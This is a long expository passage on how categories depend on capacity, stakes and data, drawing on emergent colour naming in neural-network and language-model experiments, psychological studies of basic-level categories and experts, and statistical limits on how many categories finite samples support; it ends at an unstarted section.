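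Simple vocabularies were not enough to win every time. To show this, Chaabouni and colleagues built other vocabularies by grouping the chips with a standard clustering algorithm. For each level of difficulty, they looked for the simplest vocabulary that never led to a mistake.

| Minimum distance (percentile) | Best network: complexity in bits | Best network: success | Clustering without mistakes: complexity in bits |
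|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.50 | 95.45% | 5.39 |
| 30 | 2.28 | 96.97% | 4.34 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 95.76% | 4.01 |
| 50 | 2.68 | 98.79% | 3.75 |
| 60 | 2.17 | 96.97% | 3.44 |
| 70 | 2.30 | 97.56% | 3.39 |
| 80 | 2.24 | 98.78% | 3.12 |

In the hardest game, a code of 2.50 bits raised the listener's success from chance (50 per cent) to 95 per cent. Removing the remaining mistakes would take at most another 2.89 bits, giving a perfect code of 5.39 bits, equivalent to about 42 equally common words with sharp boundaries. This is an upper bound because another way of grouping the chips might allow perfect play with fewer bits. The networks stopped far short of a perfect code even though their training rewarded every additional success.

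The networks also avoided two-word vocabularies, which are very rare in human languages. In one version of the game, two words would have been enough for perfect play, but the networks still used at least three. Chaabouni and colleagues say they cannot explain this.

### Smoother messages and larger networks

The vocabularies might have stayed small because the speaker had to send a single word or because the networks were limited in size. Chaabouni and colleagues tested both possibilities.

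A neural network normally learns by working out how a small change in each of its connections would affect the result. A choice between whole words can't change by a small amount, so this information cannot travel back from the listener to the speaker. Researchers use two methods to get round the problem. In REINFORCE, the speaker always sends one whole word and makes it more or less likely in future depending on how the game went. In the Gumbel-Softmax method, the speaker sends a blend of all 1,024 words during training, in the proportions

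y = softmax((g + log p)/τ)

Here p contains the speaker's probabilities for the words, g is random noise, and the softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how even the shares are. If the speaker gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the blend without noise is 90 to 10 at a temperature of 1 and about 55 to 45 at a temperature of 10. At temperatures near 0, almost the whole blend is one word. A smooth blend can convey much more than a single word because the listener can use the exact shares.

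With the minimum distance fixed at the 50th percentile, the researchers ran 60 games at each of the temperatures 1, 5 and 10, and 180 with REINFORCE, which fails more often. Smoother messages led to more complex vocabularies. REINFORCE produced the simplest ones, even though its training included a term that encourages the speaker to spread its choices over many words. At a temperature of 10, the vocabularies were also clearly further from the theoretical limit. Training with continuous messages therefore led the networks to learn finer categories, which they kept after training, when every speaker sent single words.

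Enlarging the speaker network made the colour vocabulary simpler, but only when the messages were discrete. Changing the size of the listener had no significant effect on the vocabulary's complexity. If coarse colour names came from a shortage of memory, a larger speaker would be expected to produce a more complex vocabulary. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that a discrete channel makes each bit hard to transmit, so a more capable speaker uses its extra capacity to find a code that needs fewer bits and still works reasonably well.

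That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The standard speaker was also large for its task, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and about three million connections for 330 chips. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about learners whose memory is actually limited.

The networks used fewer than 3 of the 10 bits that a choice among 1,024 words can carry. They were probably limited by the difficulty of agreeing on a code by trial and error, rather than by the channel's capacity. A new word is useful only once both networks treat it in the same way. Chaabouni and colleagues also point to the game in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, in which the listener must reconstruct the colour from the word without seeing any candidates. Its networks also reached an efficient balance between complexity and accuracy, and the complexity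 of their vocabulary depended on how much noise the researchers added to the channel.

### The shape of the categories

In these games a preference for simple codes appeared without anyone asking for it. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, built the preference in, so that they could adjust it. Their networks maximize

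λ_U × utility − λ_I × divergence − λ_C × I(M;W)

Utility is success in the game, and the divergence is the gap between the speaker's belief and the listener's. The three weights λ set how much each term counts. Utility and divergence can favour different words. For example, a passenger might have only two words to guide an inattentive driver. The best words mean "straight" and "veering" if the car only has to stay on course, but each cover half of the circle if the driver should know the angle of the wheel as exactly as possible.

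In a colour game, Tucker and colleagues gave utility and divergence equal weight, then gradually raised the penalty on complexity. The networks' vocabularies moved along the theoretical limit through the whole range of human languages. A five-word vocabulary resembled that of Ifugao, and a more complex one resembled that of Chiquitano. Their average dissimilarity to human vocabularies was 0.15, compared with about 0.4 for networks trained only on success in the game. In another experiment, networks described photographs of objects. Rewarding accurate beliefs helped them with kinds of images that were absent from their training, and penalizing complexity brought their messages closer to English. A learner with more capacity might therefore have words that work in more situations but match ours less well. Because the researchers imposed the penalty themselves, the experiments show only what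 such a limit would do if people had it.

A vocabulary of the right size can still group colours in strange ways, but human colour categories are usually convex, which means that any colour lying between two examples of "green" is also green. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) surveys attempts to explain regularities like this one by showing that such meanings are easier to learn or make communication efficient.

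Colour categories can easily lose their convexity. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) taught networks English colour names from about 12,400 examples, then had them play a communication game with a target colour chip and two others. To measure convexity, they took the smallest convex region containing all of a word's colours and calculated the share of it that the word covered. The average fell from 0.60 after the English training to 0.24 after play with a single listener, although success in the game rose from 87 to 94 per cent. The two networks had in effect developed shared meanings of their own for the words, and "green" now covered scattered patches of colour space.

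When one speaker played with 5 listeners in turn, convexity was 0.28, and with 30 listeners it was 0.31, compared with 0.32 for the English speakers in the same data. Zhang and colleagues argue that private agreements are harder to make with many partners. However, they kept the total amount of play constant, so each of the 30 listeners had only a thirtieth of it, and the shorter time with each partner may partly explain the increase. Adding listeners also moved the words further from English. The average distance between a word's typical colour in the networks and in English rose from 40 units with one listener to 49 with thirty. It fell to about 28 when the researchers also repeated rare colour words in the lessons until each had 200 examples.

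### Efficient vocabularies that no language uses

The efficiency of human languages does not explain their colour categories, because Carlsson and colleagues showed that many alternative categories are also efficient. They generated 800 artificial vocabularies, 100 for each size from 3 to 10 words. For each vocabulary, they chose random colour chips as category centres and made a name less probable the further a colour lay from that name's centre. They kept only vocabularies whose complexity fell within the human range.

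All of these vocabularies came close to the theoretical limit, and they tended to be more efficient than the real languages. Yet 38 per cent were clearly unlike every language in the survey, with a dissimilarity of at least 0.29 to the nearest one, and these were also more efficient than the real languages. This limits what the test with shifted names can prove, because although a real vocabulary is usually more efficient than shifted copies of itself, a quite different vocabulary can be more efficient still.

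Carlsson and colleagues looked for the missing ingredient in the way languages pass from one generation to the next. In iterated learning, each learner picks up a convention from examples that the previous learner produced, and then produces examples for the next. Their version, which uses small networks with 25 hidden units, repeats the following steps for up to 250 generations:

1. A new speaker learns from 300 pairs of a colour and its name, produced by the previous speaker, and a new listener then learns from the new speaker.
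2. The two play a game in which the listener hears a name and chooses one of the 330 chips. The reward is e^(−0.001d²), where d is the distance between the chosen chip and the right one, so a guess 26 units away still earns half the full reward.
3. The speaker names 300 randomly drawn colours for the next generation.

Colours can repeat among the 300, so a new speaker sees fewer than 200 different chips on average and has to generalize to the rest.

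The resulting vocabularies were efficient, and all were within the human range of complexity, even when the networks had 100 words available. They were also more similar to real languages than the random vocabularies were. When Carlsson and colleagues started the process from the random vocabularies least like human languages, the average dissimilarity to the nearest language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. The process also came closer to the simplest languages than the bottleneck theory does. Most of its three-word vocabularies resembled real ones, and only a minority resembled the theoretical optimum, in which yellow gets its own word early.

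They then removed parts of the process. Learning across generations without the game gave vocabularies that were simpler than human ones, and about 6 per cent of them collapsed into a single word for all colours. Playing the game for one generation, without passing the words on, gave vocabularies well above the human range of complexity.

This last result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the earlier experiments on discrete messages. Carlsson's speakers also sent single words and learned by REINFORCE, yet communication on its own produced complex vocabularies. The difference is probably due to the games. Chaabouni's listeners only had to tell a target from one other chip, while Carlsson's chose among all 330 and received a higher reward for closer guesses. A discrete channel favours simple codes, but a game that rewards precision can outweigh that pressure. In Carlsson's experiments,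 the need to teach the vocabulary from a small sample kept it small.

Carlsson and colleagues do not claim to know which features of their process are essential. Their networks also communicate without context, which people rely on to work out what a speaker means.

### Language models as learners

Iterated learning can also reveal a learner's own preferences. If every learner in a chain applies the rules of probability and starts with the same assumptions, the chain eventually produces each vocabulary as often as its probability under those assumptions, regardless of the starting vocabulary. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, used this method to study large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human text rather than from a colour game.

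They began by asking 39 models to name the 330 chips in English. Many of the models used a simpler colour vocabulary than English speakers do. Larger models that had undergone instruction tuning, a later stage of training on following requests, generally did better, and Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to English. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Gemma, though it is much larger.

A model might name colours well only because its training data included a lot of text about them, so the second experiment used invented words. The model saw examples that each paired three numbers with a made-up label, then labelled all the chips. The instructions called the numbers features and never mentioned colour. A sample of the model's labels became the examples for the next round. Each chain of rounds started from random labels and allowed 2 to 14 words. Xu and colleagues had run a similar experiment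 with people in 2013, using 2 to 6 words and 13 generations.

All four models in this experiment turned random labels into nearly efficient vocabularies within about four rounds. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the range of complexity found in human languages. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B settled on simple vocabularies at the lower end of that range. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that this difference comes from how well a model learns from examples in its prompt. When the vocabulary had 14 words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and most models immediately fell back to a simple vocabulary. Smaller models mostly failed to produce usable categories.

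The explanation fits these results, but it remains a conjecture, because only one of the four models succeeded and the models differ in size, training data and much else. When Imel and Zaslavsky shifted the labels round the hue circle, the real vocabularies were clearly better than the shifted ones only for Gemini. Computers often represent colours as three numbers between 0 and 1, so a model may have recognized the numbers as colours. To see whether the result depends on colour, Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini pictures of circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Its categories again became more compact from round to round, though this test was small and did not measure efficiency.

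### A limit on communication and a limit on memory

Extra capacity had opposite effects in the two kinds of experiment. Chaabouni's larger speakers simplified their vocabularies, while the language model that learned best from examples sustained richer ones. The difference depends on what each learner found difficult. Chaabouni's speakers had plenty of room for 330 names and had to get their meaning across to a listener. The language models had no listener, but each model in a chain had to reconstruct a whole vocabulary from a few dozen examples. Distinctions that it failed to learn were lost for good, so a better learner preserves more distinctions. The chains were also limited to 14 words, which can carry at most 3.8 bits, so they could not show whether an even better learner would go far beyond human vocabularies.

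A larger memory does not always help models agree on a code, either. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), pairs of language models invented codes for objects that differed in features such as colour, shape and size. Models with a notebook succeeded even when they could look back over only 10 rounds of the game. For models without one, doubling the visible history from 20 rounds to 40 brought no improvement, because they lacked a way to turn past rounds into a settled convention. Even with notebooks, most pairs ended up with a list of separate messages for whole objects rather than an elegant code. Some speakers later reassigned a message to a different object, which confused their partners.

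These results suggest that a learner with vastly more memory than a person would not necessarily develop finer shared colour words, as long as it has to agree on single words with others. Its words might even become coarser. Precise tasks would favour finer words, and so would a channel that carries continuous signals, which two machines could use between themselves. Such a channel largely removes the reason for coarse names, and in Chaabouni's experiments the categories did become finer with one.

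Colour words, however, name only the categories that people share. Anyone with normal colour vision can distinguish many pairs of colour chips that they call by the same name. When one word is not enough, people add others. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which speakers gave longer descriptions when the colours were harder to tell apart. The size of a colour vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of how finely a learner divides up the world for its own use.

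## Birdwatchers, dog experts and the basic level of categories

An experienced birdwatcher may see a chipping sparrow where most people see a bird. The birdwatcher's brain is no larger than anyone else's, but it makes finer distinctions in this one area. Studying experts can therefore show how categories change while total capacity stays much the same. Some of the evidence comes from what experts say, and some from how fast they recognize things, which depends less on who is listening.

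### The level that comes first

A beagle can correctly be called a beagle, a dog or an animal. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that people favour a middle level, and named it the basic level. Psychologists call the broader categories superordinate and the narrower ones subordinate.

The researchers gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, and asked them to list each object's attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Furniture had 3 attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs had 9 on average, but narrower types such as kitchen chairs had only slightly more, at 10.3.

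Students also preferred the basic level when they named pictures. Of the 1,618 names they wrote, 1,595 were basic. Some students saw two varieties of every object, which they could have distinguished only by using narrower names, but they still wrote basic names such as "chair". In another experiment, students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds on average for basic names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate ones.

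Plants and animals gave an unexpected result. Brent Berlin had found that plant names tend to start at the level of oak and maple, so Rosch and colleagues expected their students to treat that level as basic. But the students listed 9 attributes for trees and only 10.3 for particular trees such as maples, so their basic level was "tree". The researchers suspected that city dwellers didn't know what distinguishes a maple. The answers of one participant, a former airplane mechanic, also suggested that the basic level depends on knowledge. He listed far more attributes for particular types of airplane than the others did, and he pictured airplanes from below, with their engines in view.

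### Category utility

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level by how well attributes signal a category. They noted a difficulty with using ordinary probability for this, which is that the broadest category would always win. Something that barks is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a dog. The psychologists James Corter and Mark Gluck later proposed a measure called category utility, which avoids the problem by asking how well a category predicts features and how often it applies:

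utility of c = P(c) × [Σ P(f|c)² − Σ P(f)²]

P(c) is the probability that an object belongs to category c, and the sums run over all features f. The terms are squared because the formula is based on someone who guesses each feature as often as it occurs. If a feature is present 30 per cent of the time, they guess it 30 per cent of the time and are right to do so 9 per cent of the time. The bracket is the average number of extra features they get right once they know the category.

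Suppose the sixteen animals in the earlier example are breeds or species that someone meets equally often. All dogs share three features that no other kind has, and the same is true of cats, birds and snakes. Each breed or species also has one feature of its own. Someone guessing an animal's features without knowing its category gets 12 × (1/4)² + 16 × (1/16)², or about 0.81, right on average.

- "Dog" raises this to 3 + 4 × (1/4)², or 3.25. The gain is 2.44, and a quarter of the animals are dogs, so the utility is 0.61.
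- "Beagle" raises it to 4. The gain is 3.19, but only one animal in sixteen is a beagle, so the utility is 0.20.
- "Animal" applies to everything and raises nothing, so its utility is 0.

A group that combines dogs and cats scores 0.41, so the single kinds are the best level. If an expert knows three distinctive features of each breed, the same number that distinguish dogs in general, "dog" still scores higher than "beagle", 0.70 to 0.32. "Beagle" would score higher only if the expert knew more than 36 distinctive features of every breed.

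The result depends on which animals the person meets. For someone who meets only the four kinds of bird, "bird" has a utility of zero, and a single distinctive feature is enough to give "robin" a higher utility. Category utility therefore predicts that experts will keep the usual basic level if they encounter many kinds of things, but not if they deal only with birds.

### Experts in one field and novices in another

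Fifteen years after Rosch's experiments, *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) compared 12 dog experts with 12 birdwatchers. All had at least ten years' experience, and most had more than twenty. Every participant did the same tasks with both dogs and birds, as an expert on one and a novice on the other. Differences in general intelligence or motivation therefore cannot explain the main result.

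In the first task, people listed features. Outside their own field, they added many more features for "dog" or "bird" than for a particular breed or species. In their own field, they added almost as many for the narrow category as for the basic one, and about three quarters of the features added for the narrow category applied to only one of the breeds or species they were asked about.

In the second task the experts named pictures as quickly as possible. They used narrow names for 57 per cent of the pictures in their own field and 21 per cent of those in the other. Birdwatchers gave the species for 74 per cent of the bird pictures, but dog experts gave the breed for only 40 per cent of the dog pictures.

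In the third task, participants read a category name, saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether it matched. The table gives the average times for correct matches, in milliseconds.

| Participants and pictures | Breed or species | "Dog" or "bird" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Birdwatchers, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
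| Birdwatchers, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

Outside their own field, the experts took 90 milliseconds longer on average to confirm the narrow name than the basic one. Within their field, the difference disappeared. Expertise had not made them slower at the basic level. Dog experts recognized a dog as a dog about 100 milliseconds faster than a bird as a bird, and birdwatchers were about equally fast at both.

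Tanaka and other psychologists later called these results a downward shift, because the level at which an expert first recognizes an object moves from "bird" to "sparrow". The name is a little misleading, since experts were fast at both levels. In 1991, Tanaka and Taylor rejected the idea that experts form a new basic level, because Rosch had defined the basic level as the broadest one at which things look alike, and dogs look alike to dog experts too. In their view, expertise made the narrow level easier to reach. Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis reached a compatible conclusion in 1997 after studying songbird enthusiasts with different amounts of expertise. As expertise grew, narrower categories gained the advantages of the basic level, but the original basic level kept its advantages too.

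Experts were equally fast with "robin" and "bird", but some theories predict that they would be faster with "robin" if their basic level had moved down. Tanaka and Taylor thought a faster response to "robin" unlikely for typical birds because the species look so similar. *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) had found that basic categories differ from other levels in the parts people list for them. A beak is enough to identify a bird, but identifying the species requires seeing the beak's length or colour. In the feature lists, people added a qualifier to only 14 per cent of the parts they named at the basic level, but to 78 per cent at the narrow level.

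### Recognition at a glance

Finer distinctions take longer to see. *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert, 2022) describes an experiment by Pierre Jolicoeur and colleagues in which people classified pictures shown for either 75 milliseconds or one second. With the shorter display, they were slower and less accurate at narrow categories such as "collie". A brief display limits how much information viewers can collect, however much memory they have.

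With even shorter displays, people can recognise the broadest categories faster than basic-level ones. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) flashed photographs for 26 milliseconds and asked people to lift a finger if they saw a target. People took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to respond to a bird or a dog than to any animal. This reverses the order that Rosch and colleagues found. Macé and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured the basic level because they required people to connect pictures with words, which takes time.

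In a second experiment, people found dogs as quickly as they found animals when the photographs without dogs contained no animals at all. They slowed down only when they had to reject other animals. The delay therefore comes from telling dogs apart from other animals, not from the category "dog" itself. Telling a dog from a landscape takes no more bits of information than telling an animal from a landscape.

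Recordings of brain activity fit this account. Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025), in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, recorded from electrodes on people's scalps as they looked for either animals or birds. When people looked for animals, the researchers could not distinguish the responses to birds from those to other animals, but when people looked for birds, the responses differed from about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The difference between responses to other animals and vehicles did not depend on the task. The brain seems to distinguish birds from other animals only when a decision requires it, at least as far as electrodes on the scalp can detect.

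Experts take in more information from each glance. In *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*, Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2023) asked 15 bird experts and 15 novices whether two grey pictures showed the same species. On some trials a mask followed the viewer's gaze and hid what they were looking at directly, leaving only the edges of the picture visible. Experts and novices moved their eyes in much the same way, but among the fastest answers the mask impaired experts' performance less, because they were using more of the information away from the centre of their gaze. Hagen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing colour from the pictures impaired experts more than novices, apparently because experts had learned to rely on details that novices ignore.

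### Practice, stakes and capacity

Experts might have finer categories because they have practised, because mistakes matter more to them, or because they have more capacity. The example with sixteen animals helps to separate these explanations. In its original version, confusing two animals of the same kind had a loss of 1 and confusing animals of different kinds had a loss of 10. The learner named the kind when the penalty per bit was between 0.375 and 3.47.

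Suppose the learner takes up birdwatching, or starts judging at dog shows, and a mistake within a kind now has a loss of 5. Nothing else changes, including the learner's capacity. Recording only the kind leads to such a mistake three times in four, so its expected loss rises from 0.75 to 3.75. A full record takes two more bits and has no loss, so it is now better whenever those bits add less than 3.75 to the total, which means a penalty below 1.875 per bit. At a penalty of 1 per bit, the learner used to say "dog" and now says "beagle".

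Higher stakes also narrow the range of penalties in which the middle level is best. Keeping no record now has an expected loss of 8.44, so naming the kind is better only when the penalty is below 2.34. The highest penalty at which "dog" is the best answer used to be nine times the lowest, and now it is only a quarter higher than the lowest.

Practice reduces the effort each fine distinction takes, because the person has learned where to look. In the original example, suppose the bits that identify the kind still have a penalty of 1 each, but practice lowers the penalty on the two bits that identify the breed. Once that penalty falls below 0.375 per bit, naming the breed becomes the better choice, even though the stakes are still low. More capacity, by contrast, would lower the penalty on every bit in every field.

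Within one field, the three changes can produce the same behaviour, because the best code depends only on how large the losses are relative to the penalties. Their effects differ in other fields. If birdwatchers simply had more capacity than other people, they should also recognize dog breeds quickly, but they did not. Tanaka and Taylor also cite research on a whole community, the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, who usually identify plants at the level of oak rather than tree. Their livelihood depends on plants, which gives them both higher stakes and more practice than Rosch's students.

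Practice and stakes are harder to separate, since people mostly practise what matters to them. *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise* gave people equal numbers of lessons on owls and wading birds, but varied whether they had to learn the species or only the family. Learning the species did more to help them tell new birds apart, so looking at birds is not enough, and the lessons need to reward the finer distinction. The only reward in the laboratory was a correct answer, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much the larger stakes of birdwatching would add.

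The dog experts' results suggest that practice can make a specific category quick to recognize, but that people may still use the general word when the distinction doesn't matter. The experts confirmed a breed as fast as they confirmed "dog", yet they usually said "dog" when they named a picture. Tanaka and Taylor explain that dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two particular breeds, whereas the point of birdwatching is to identify species. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the naming task.

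### An expert in everything

If experts are a guide, a learner that was expert in every field would add fine categories and keep the coarse ones. None of these studies found experts who had lost the basic level. Keeping it also takes very little storage, since anything stored as "beagle" is already known to be a dog. The coarse category helps when a picture is too brief or blurred to show the breed, and it is the only one the learner can use for a breed it has never seen.

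However, human experts might keep the coarse level for other reasons. Most English speakers learn "dog" long before "beagle", and dog experts still have to talk to people who know nothing about dogs. But Tzeltal children learn narrow plant names before broader ones, according to a study that Tanaka and Taylor cite. They still learn the broader names, which is some evidence that these are useful in themselves, though the children also hear adults use them.

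Nearly everyone is an expert on faces. Tanaka later found that people identify a familiar face by name as fast as they identify it as human. With faces, the narrow category that experts recognize quickly is a single person, and people still see faces as human.

Rosch and colleagues doubted that refinement could continue indefinitely. Their mechanic thought that single-engine and twin-engine Cessnas were much alike, and would probably have put them below his basic level. The researchers proposed that every hierarchy has a floor, below which new distinctions add fewer attributes than the resulting categories share. One could keep creating basic categories only by narrowing the world under consideration, for instance to short Phillips screwdrivers of slightly different lengths. The researchers wrote that this might describe "the classification system of a specialized machine" but not the mind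 of a human expert. The floor depends partly on the world, so more capacity would not remove it. But attributes count only if the learner notices them, so a learner with better senses or more data might find a lower floor than the mechanic did.

An expert can stand in for a more capable learner only within a single field. There, multiplying every loss by five would change the best code in the same way as cutting the penalty per bit to a fifth. But in the birdwatching example, only the losses within a kind rose. The learner still names the breed at any penalty below 1.875 per bit, as it would if the losses had stayed the same and that penalty had been cut to a fifth. At higher penalties the two cases differ, because naming the kind is worthwhile only up to 2.34 per bit with the higher losses, whereas with the penalty cut it would be worthwhile as long as the penalty before the cut was below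 17.3.

The comparison between an expert and a learner with more computing power fails across fields, because an expert has spent a decade or more on one subject and could not spend that time on others. None of these experiments measured whether expertise in birds makes people worse at anything else. They also don't show whether a learner with fine categories in all fields would find groupings that cut across them, such as certain birds and trees that share a feature, which no specialist is in a position to notice. The entry point, the category that comes to a person first, may not apply to such a learner either, since a machine with computing steps to spare could work out every level before it had to act.

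## How many categories a finite sample can support

A learner with fine categories in every field would need enough observations to support them all. If it has seen only three sparrows, a bigger memory will not help it work out which of their features are typical of the species and which are peculiar to those three birds. In that case the limit is data, and for simple problems one can calculate how fine a description a given amount of data allows.

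Suppose a learner tosses a bent coin N times to find out how often it lands heads. If the true proportion is p, the share of heads in the sample typically misses it by about one standard error, √(p(1−p)/N). For 100 tosses, the standard error is 0.05 for a fair coin and about 0.01 for a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred. The learner cannot reliably distinguish two coins whose proportions differ by less than this. Laying standard errors end to end from p = 0 to p = 1 gives

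number of standard errors = π√N

which is 31 for 100 tosses and 314 for 10,000. Halving the size of the smallest difference the learner can detect therefore takes four times as many tosses. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, use this number as the length of the range of possible coins. They mention that John Kerrich, who was interned for five years, managed only 10,000 tosses.

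The learner needs hardly any memory to reach this limit. The number of heads contains all the information the tosses give about the coin, and storing it takes at most 6.7 bits for 100 tosses and 13.3 bits for 10,000. Remembering the order of the tosses, or having a million times more computing power, would not help the learner estimate the proportion more accurately.

### Extra categories that fit noise

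The same problem arises when a learner groups things by what they predict, because it has to estimate the predictions from a sample. Still and Bialek (2004), in *How many clusters?*, studied this for the information bottleneck, which assumes that the learner knows the true probabilities. In practice the learner has only observed frequencies, and the accuracy calculated from them keeps rising with each new category, even when the new categories no longer correspond to anything real.

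Suppose someone tosses two identical fair coins ten times each and gets six heads with one and four with the other. Judging by these frequencies, knowing which coin was tossed gives 0.03 bits of information about the outcome. The true value is 0, and chance differences can only raise the measured value.

Still and Bialek work out the average size of this error and subtract it. When each thing belongs to exactly one category, the result is

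corrected accuracy = measured accuracy − K × C / (2N ln 2)

Here C is the number of categories, N is the number of observations and K is the number of values that the predicted variable can take. The error grows with K × C because the learner has to estimate K probabilities for every category. Each additional category generally adds less to the measured accuracy than the one before, but adds the same amount to the error. The corrected accuracy therefore peaks, and the number of categories at the peak is the largest that the data support.

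The researchers tested the method on artificial data about 50 things in five groups. They drew each thing's measurements from a bell curve whose width depended on its group, then sorted the measurements into 100 bins. With 100 measurements per thing, a new category had to add at least 0.014 bits to be worthwhile, and the method found four groups. With 200 or more it found all five, and it still found five with 5,000. In other tests with heavily overlapping groups and scarce data, it found too few groups but never too many.

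Another data set had no natural number of groups. The points lay scattered around a ring, and the learner had to group 50 vertical strips of the picture by the heights of the points in them. Up to a few thousand points, the best number of categories grew roughly as the number of points to the power of 2/3, so eight times as much data supported about four times as many categories. The number of categories then levelled off at about 25. More data would not have raised it further, because the left half of the ring mirrors the right half and the 50 strips therefore form 25 pairs with identical predictions.

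The correction also limits how large β, the weight on accuracy, can usefully be, even with unlimited memory. According to Still and Bialek's formulas, the highest useful β lies between 2N/(KC) and 2N/C. With 10,000 observations (N), 10 equally common categories (C) and 100 possible values (K), it is between 20 and 2,000. Above the highest useful value, the learner would be fitting noise.

The correction worked well in Still and Bialek's simulations, but it is an approximation that uses only the largest term of a series they could not prove converges. The ceiling also depends on the learner having to discover what each thing predicts. If the learner is given the losses in advance, as in the example with sixteen animals, sampling error does not limit the number of useful categories.

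Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, proved that if a learner fixes a grouping before it sees the sample, the error in the measured accuracy is at most roughly proportional to C × log N / √N, where C is the number of categories and N is the sample size. Doubling the number of categories therefore takes somewhat more than four times as much data for the same guarantee. The bound does not depend on the number of different things in the world, which can even be infinite. A learner can thus judge a coarse grouping of words by topic from a sample far too small to estimate the probabilities for each word. If it uses the same sample to choose the grouping, the number of different words does matter.

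These guarantees are very cautious. For ten categories, ten possible outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, the bound at 10,000 observations is nearly twice the most information that ten categories could carry, so it guarantees nothing. At a million observations, it remains more than a quarter of that maximum. Still and Bialek's formula gives an average error of less than 0.01 bits even with 10,000 observations.

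### The starting assumptions that teach the most

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive. Mattingly and colleagues looked for the prior that maximizes the mutual information between the hypotheses and the data, which is how much the learner expects to learn from an experiment. For a single coin toss, the best prior assigns probability one half each to a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. The toss then provides 1 bit of information. If the learner instead considered every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely, the toss would provide only 0.28 bits.

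With more tosses, the best prior includes intermediate proportions, but still only a finite number of them. When the range of possibilities is ten standard errors long, which for a coin means about ten tosses, the best prior in a similar model has five values. The number of values grows as the length to the power of 4/3, or as N to the power of 2/3 for a coin tossed N times. The gaps between values shrink faster than the standard error, so rounding to these values loses no more than rounding to the digits one can hope to measure.

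This prior can also merge categories. Suppose a Geiger counter records clicks from equal amounts of two radioactive isotopes, and the learner wants to know their decay rates. With very noisy data, the best prior includes only two extreme cases, in which both isotopes decay instantly or neither decays at all. With better data, it adds cases in which the two rates are equal, which treats the isotopes as one. It gives substantial weight to different rates only when the data are much better. Mattingly and colleagues estimate that moving from one useful parameter to two takes about 50 times as many repetitions, perhaps the difference between a week of measurements and a year. In realistic models, some parameters could not be learned even from centuries of such measurements and would require a different kind of experiment.

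They compare their prior with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that is optimal in the limit of infinite data. The Jeffreys prior spreads probability over all the parameters, including those the experiment cannot detect, and these can strongly affect its predictions about the detectable ones. *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017), a follow-up, notes that adding irrelevant parameters does not change the discrete prior. This is a reason to prefer a simple model regardless of how much memory or computing power a complicated one needs.

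However, the discrete prior depends on how much data the learner plans to collect. Someone who plans ten tosses and someone who plans a thousand start with different beliefs about the same coin, and both almost certainly rule out its true proportion. If the experiment goes on longer than planned, the learner has to replace its prior, and Bayes' theorem does not describe that step. Mattingly and colleagues accept these consequences because they regard the amount of data as part of the experiment.

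A learner that already knows how common each kind of coin is does not need such a prior. With enough computing power, it can keep every fine-grained hypothesis, weight each one by its probability and average their predictions. This does not cause overfitting, because the learner never commits to a single hypothesis. Scarce data leave it unsure which of many nearby hypotheses is true, but do not force it to discard distinctions.

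### Categories that grow with the data

Statisticians often use the Chinese restaurant process when they do not want to fix the number of categories in advance. In this model, items are customers who arrive one at a time, and categories are the tables where they sit. Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a number called the concentration. With a concentration of 1, the nth customer starts a new table with probability 1/n, so the expected number of tables after n customers is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n.

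| Observations | Coin: standard errors in the range | Expected categories, concentration 1 | Expected categories, concentration 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 7.5 | 46.7 |
| 10,000 | 314 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,142 | 14.4 | 115.6 |

With a concentration of 1, a thousand times more data roughly doubles the expected number of categories, from 7.5 to 14.4. The model places no limit on memory, since the restaurant keeps track of every customer. Growth is slow because the model assumes that new kinds of thing in the world become increasingly rare. The concentration expresses how diverse the learner expects the world to be, so these figures do not show how many categories real data would support.

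The model also predicts very few one-of-a-kind items. With a concentration of 1, the expected number of tables with a single customer is 1, whether the restaurant has a hundred customers or a million. If real data followed this pattern, a learner could ignore such items and lose almost nothing, but large collections of images and text contain many more of them.

### The case for storing rare examples

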